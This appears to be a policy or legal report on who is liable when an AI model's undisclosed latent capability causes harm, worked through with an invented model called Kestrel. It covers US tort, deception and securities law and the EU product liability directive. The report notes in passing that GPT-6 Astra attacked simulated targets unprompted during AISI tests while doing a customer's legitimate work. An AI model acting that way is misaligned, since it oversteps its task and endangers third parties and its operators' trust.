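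## Who is responsible for a capability nobody disclosed

The reporting laws leave open who pays if an undisclosed capability injures somebody. Courts decide that under general rules on negligence, defective products and deception, which can apply even if no statute required the developer to report anything.

Suppose criminals use Kestrel, the invented model from the last section, to break into a hospital's network in 2027, and a patient dies because the machines she depends on stop working. Her family sues the developer. Kestrel's weights don't change that year, but the family's case depends heavily on the date of the attack and on what the developer knew, or could have known, by then.

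### Three kinds of fault

If the attack happened in August, the developer had known since 1 June that Kestrel could break into networks and had not disclosed it. If it happened in May, the developer didn't know, but it had tested with only 2 million tokens per run, although AISI had already shown that 50 million were affordable. If the attack relied on a method invented in April, perhaps no test in February could have revealed the capability.

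| Situation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knew and stayed silent | A test result that responsible staff had read, with no warning or safeguard afterwards | A dated warning, or proof that staff had reasonable doubts about the result |
| Did not know but should have tested | Known, affordable methods that the developer left out, and a rerun in which they work | A record of reasonable tests that found nothing |
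| Could not have known | Proof that the best methods of the time fail on the same snapshot | An earlier publication of the method, or a similar finding about another model |

The law generally treats a company as knowing whatever its employees learn in the course of their work, so the engineer's discovery probably counts as the company's knowledge even if no manager heard about it. If managers suspected the capability and cancelled a test to avoid finding out, many American courts would treat that as knowledge too, under a doctrine called wilful blindness.

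Proving that the developer should have tested is harder, because the argument is about a test nobody ran. But if the developer kept the February snapshot, an expert can run that test now, with February's scaffold and 50 million tokens per run. Suppose Kestrel succeeds in 6 of 30 runs. At that 20% success rate, the same test in February would have had a 99.9% chance of finding the capability.

If Kestrel succeeds only once in 30 runs, the estimated chance that the February test would have found the capability falls to 64%. But one success in 30 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 17%, and at 0.1% the test would almost certainly have found nothing. American civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so the expert needs many more runs to establish whether the chance is above 50%. If Kestrel never succeeds with the old scaffold, the question becomes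 whether the developer could have built the better one in time.

If developers were punished only for failing to disclose capabilities they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for them. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US federal appeals court held makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products. Under that approach, a developer's ignorance of a capability is no excuse if a reasonable test would have revealed it.

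No court has settled how much testing is reasonable for a language model. AISI's published costs and the elicitation standard in the EU's Code of Practice would be obvious places to start.

### Warning people after release

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) summarises American case law, and many judges follow it. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if the seller left out a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. Section 10 deals with risks that come to light later. It makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so, which depends on four conditions:

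1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

All four conditions must hold. Kestrel's developer met the first by 1 June, and emailing a warning takes little effort. It is harder to say whom the developer should have warned. It has a list of its customers, but the hospital was not one of them, and telling a criminal customer what Kestrel can do would make things worse. The developer could have notified hospital security teams, though a court might doubt that it could have identified every likely target. Section 10 is much better suited to cases where the user is also the person in danger.

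Section 10 is especially useful for latent capabilities because it can apply even if the product was not defective when the developer sold it. According to the commentary, constant monitoring is too burdensome for most sellers, but they should investigate when they have reason to suspect a serious unknown risk. The commentary also notes that courts impose a continuing duty to test on makers of prescription drugs. Developers of advanced models are much like drug makers in this respect, since new uses and side effects keep appearing after release. However, no court is bound to accept the comparison, and some states recognise a narrower duty after sale or none.

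For a hosted model, the family may not need section 10. The developer still supplies Kestrel every day, so the family could argue that each sign-up after 1 June was a new sale, made with full knowledge of the risk. It couldn't argue this about copies of an open-weight model that people downloaded in February.

#### Is a chatbot a product?

These rules cover products, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. California has grouped together a dozen lawsuits over psychological harm. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings in those lawsuits call ChatGPT a "software based service".

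The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a companion chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether she found the chatbot to be a product. National Law Review reports that she did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The order treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. But this was an early ruling on whether the case could continue, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

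A California judge made a similar distinction in June 2026 when upholding a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026), the judge found enough evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff, whatever content she saw. Meta expects to win on appeal. If the distinction survives, a claim that Kestrel lacked adequate safeguards should be easier to bring than a claim that it wrote something harmful.

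### Misleading customers and investors

The argument about products doesn't matter under deception law, which concerns what the developer told people. Under long-standing policy, the Federal Trade Commission expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a safety claim can be deceptive even if the company believed it. The February tests were a poor basis for the word "cannot" in Kestrel's system card. In practice, a developer has to test its model before making reassuring claims, but this duty doesn't apply to a developer that makes none.

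Investors have a separate remedy under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, which forbids statements about material facts that are false, or that mislead because of what they leave out, in connection with buying or selling securities. A plaintiff must show that the company acted knowingly or, in most courts, recklessly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. Kestrel's developer could therefore probably withhold the June result from investors without breaking that part of the rule. If it repeated the February claim in a presentation to raise money in July, it would face a serious risk of liability.

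### What OpenAI knew

Several state attorneys general have based cases against OpenAI on what it claimed and what it knew. Texas sued under its deceptive trade practices law, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while releasing an undertrained product without adequate guardrails, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. OpenAI replied that it works with experts to reduce risks and that standards should apply to the whole industry.

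Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. To show that OpenAI should have known better, the states cite whistleblowers, other internal critics and OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and allege that it rushed out models with too little testing. Iowa adds a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

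These are allegations, and they mix different kinds of fault. A whistleblower's warning that testing was inadequate supports the claim that OpenAI should have tested more, but it doesn't show that OpenAI knew of a particular danger. The states would need a dated result for a specific model to show that. The Hugging Face admissions come closest, though they can't prove what OpenAI knew when it made safety claims before July.

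The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise a different question about knowledge. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Even if OpenAI could not have known his plans, it could have known that ChatGPT would answer questions from someone planning a shooting. In October, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reported a further argument, that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information. In late November, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

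On 13 April 2026, a judge declined to dismiss another federal case, over a man who killed his mother and himself. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge decided only that the case could run alongside a related one in state court. None of these rulings decides what OpenAI knew, and most of the claims concern how a chatbot treats vulnerable people, not a capability that somebody discovered later.

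### The EU's new product liability law

Liability under European law will soon depend much less on what a developer knew. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, explicitly including software, whether or not they were careless. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, add that this covers software accessed through the cloud and that AI developers count as manufacturers (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, pre-signature text, 2024). OpenAI's argument that it sells a service would therefore not help it much in Europe.

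Under this law, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless they used it exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they did not use for work at all. The patient's family could sue, but the hospital could not recover the cost of its computers.

The family would still have to show that Kestrel was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A latent capability is not automatically a defect. Courts must consider how the developer presented the product, so the word "cannot" in the system card matters again. They must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it, which could include a scaffold.

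The developer's best reply is that criminals were responsible. The law requires courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use", which one recital describes in terms of lawful behaviour. Another recital, however, keeps the manufacturer fully liable when a third party exploits a security weakness in a defective product. But that recital covers a weakness in the product itself, and Kestrel's skill is finding weaknesses in other systems. The family would have a much stronger case if Kestrel had attacked the hospital on its own while doing a customer's legitimate work, as GPT-6 Astra did to simulated targets in AISI's tests.

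#### Getting the test results

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, which describes Germany's draft law, lists testing materials, design records and monitoring data among the evidence a court could demand.

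The developer may also have to compile documents from information it already has. The recitals don't extend this duty to running new tests, so a developer that never tested for hacking has no test results to hand over. Another rule partly fills this gap. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

Germany's final act goes further than the EU requires. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and supervisory authorities. An outside evaluator holding transcripts of Kestrel's tests could presumably receive such an order, although third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets. A nondisclosure agreement may therefore protect a developer less in Germany than the developer expects.

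#### When ignorance is a defence

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The European Union's recitals define this as the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the company itself knew. Kestrel's developer can't use this defence if the February scaffold with 50 million tokens reveals the capability, because AISI had published the case for larger token budgets almost a year earlier.

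Under this wording, it also matters whether anyone *could* have discovered the defect, regardless of cost. Anthropic's two cryptographic attacks cost about $100,000 each to find, which is a lot for an evaluation but well within a large developer's means. A developer would have a better defence if the method did not exist yet, or existed only in a rival's sealed record, which nobody else could consult.

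The defence gets weaker over time for hosted models. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and the recitals apply the state of knowledge during that whole period. If somebody publishes a new elicitation method in April, a developer still serving Kestrel in May can't rely on what was known in February. The developer might argue that the law also gives the date of release as an alternative, joined by "or", and courts will have to decide whether that helps. A manufacturer also can't argue that a defect arose after release if the defect came from software within its control.

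Open weights are harder to classify. The developer can publish a safer version but can't change the copies people already have, and the recitals excuse a manufacturer when owners fail to install an update the manufacturer supplied. The law also exempts free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside any commercial activity. That exemption probably covers a university that gives away a model but not a company that releases weights to attract customers to its paid service, though courts have yet to decide.

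Claims expire 10 years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. Somebody injured in 2038 by a capability that had been in Kestrel's weights since 2027 would normally be too late to claim.

#### Which models it covers, and where

The new law applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released on 9 December under neither law, because the old one covered only products released before that day. A correction of 7 May 2026 closed the gap, though some law firms still give the old wording. Kestrel falls under the new law, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra were released too early. A substantial update counts as a new product, so an older hosted model could come under the new law later.

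Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still listed only Hungary and Croatia in November, but that list was probably out of date, since Reed Smith gives the number and date of Lithuania's act. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

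If a state is late in implementing the directive, victims may lose out, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The state's courts must then interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not give victims all the protection the directive provides.

The rules will also differ between states that finish on time. A state that already denies manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable can keep doing so, but new exclusions must be limited to specific categories of products, proportionate and justified by the public interest. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products. A developer that could not have known about a capability might therefore have to pay in Finland but not in Germany. In Britain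 the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### When somebody else supplied the fine-tuning or the scaffold

Now suppose that the June discovery happened outside the company. A small firm called Larkfield, also invented, builds and sells a scaffold that turns Kestrel into an automatic security tester. While running in this scaffold, Kestrel breaks into a hospital that no customer had asked it to test.

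The AI Act and the product liability law have different criteria for whether Larkfield takes on the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider", the AI Act's term for a developer, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission presents this threshold as indicative.

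A third of Kestrel's training compute is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute, so it would almost never reach the threshold, and building a scaffold involves no training. People who draw out latent capabilities will therefore rarely become providers of the model, however dangerous the result. Larkfield could still be the provider of an AI *system* built on Kestrel, and would then have separate duties if the system is in a high-risk category.

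Under the product liability law, responsibility depends instead on the effect of the change. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on one's own data could qualify. So a firm could be fully liable as a manufacturer for a fine-tune that used a thousandth of the compute the AI Act's threshold requires.

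Because of the word "foresee", Larkfield's change might not count as substantial if Kestrel's developer had predicted scaffolds like Larkfield's in its risk assessment, and the developer would then be left with more of the liability. A developer that predicted nothing could try to pass that liability on. Courts can prevent this by treating the model as defective anyway, because they must consider foreseeable uses and connected products whether or not the developer wrote them down.

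Modifiers, too, can escape liability if they prove that the defect relates to a part of the product they did not change. Larkfield could argue that the hacking skill is in Kestrel's weights, which Larkfield's scaffold did not change. If the modifier fine-tuned the model, tests that distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching one would become evidence in court. The modifier can argue that the developer built the skill if ten unrelated examples bring it out, while the developer can argue that the modifier built it if that takes fifty thousand expert demonstrations. But full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little, and the law gives no guidance on what "part" means in a neural network.

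#### Developer, modifier or both

The case for making the developer responsible is that it knows the model best, can test it once on behalf of thousands of later users, and can afford to pay. Larkfield may have five employees and no way to run a proper hacking evaluation. If only Larkfield were liable, it could go bankrupt and leave the victims with nothing. The developer would also have little reason to look for capabilities that others might bring out.

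The argument for holding the modifier responsible is that it chose the use, added the final component and could have tested the combination. Making a developer pay for everything anyone does with a general tool would also be unfair, and might end open-weight releases even when their benefits are large. American law gives this position some support. Under section 5 of the *Restatement*, the supplier of a sound component is liable for the finished product only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration caused the defect.

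Measuring each party's contribution won't settle the argument, because any percentage split is arbitrary when a model and a scaffold achieve far more together than apart. It makes more sense to ask who could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost:

| Case | Developer | Modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, outside scaffold | Large share, since it can monitor use and restrict access | Large share if it advertised or ignored the dangerous use |
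| Hosted model, fine-tuned through the developer's service | Largest share, since it authorised the change and can inspect it | Share for harmful data or a misleading description |
| Open weights, a few examples bring out the skill | Large share, since a test before release could have found it | Share for distributing the result without testing |
| Open weights, extensive expert training | Small share unless it had reason to expect this | Largest share |

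The EU comes close to this for hosted fine-tuning, because a modification that the manufacturer authorises remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer does not consent to a modification merely by making it technically possible, which helps developers of open-weight models. If both parties are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. That seems best for victims, because they shouldn't need to commission an elicitation study to find out whom to sue.

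OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss shows how a developer might defend itself in the last two cases. OpenAI could use the study to prove that it tried to make the model dangerous before release and largely failed. It would still have to consider what others later managed to do, but a developer with no such record would have much less evidence to offer a court.

### Does liability discourage testing?

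A common objection to all this is that it punishes developers who look for latent capabilities. Plaintiffs can obtain the record of a test result, and the result starts the deadlines for warning and reporting. In the October lawsuits, for example, the states are using admissions that OpenAI itself published. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to investigate less, or at least to write less down.

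Some invented numbers show when the objection is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability and, if so, a 20% chance that it causes $50 million of harm unless somebody fixes it. Without a test, the expected damage is $1 million. A test costs $100,000, always finds the capability if it exists, and leads to a fix that costs $2 million and works. Then

expected cost of testing = $100,000 + 10% × $2,000,000 = $300,000

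expected cost of not testing = $1,000,000 × q

where q is the chance that a court makes an untested developer pay. If only actual knowledge counts, q is zero and the developer saves $300,000 by not looking. If the law also covers what it should have known, testing is cheaper whenever q is above 30%. Under strict liability, knowledge is irrelevant and q depends only on whether the victims can prove their case. The objection is therefore strong against liability for knowledge alone, and much weaker against the EU's approach.

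A developer's incentive not to test is strongest when it can't fix what it finds. Open weights can't be recalled once they are released, so in purely financial terms, a new test mostly produces evidence against the developer. Before release, the developer can still withhold the weights, which is a good reason to concentrate legal duties at that stage.

One reply is to make tests mandatory, so that no developer gains by staying ignorant. The EU's Code of Practice does this for its signatories. But developers can easily end up running only the mandatory tests. If the rule had specified 2 million tokens, Kestrel's developer would have complied without finding the capability.

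A safe harbour would instead protect a developer that tests properly and reports promptly. If it removed all liability, the patient's family would get no compensation from the developer. A narrower version could waive fines and punitive damages but still require compensation. Developers would then have a reason to fix the problem without facing an extra penalty for having found it. The conditions should include a realistic testing budget and the disclosure of null results, or developers would qualify with token efforts.

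Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential aviation safety reports from pilots and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. A similar channel could take reports of latent capabilities before anyone is hurt, provided that filing a report did not let the developer withhold the underlying test results from victims later.

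American evidence law already gives developers a little protection. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using a safety measure that a company took after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If Kestrel's developer added a safeguard after the patient's death, the family generally couldn't use it to prove that the model had been unsafe. However, many courts admit evidence of the investigation that led to such a measure, so a developer worried about liability would be tempted not to investigate.
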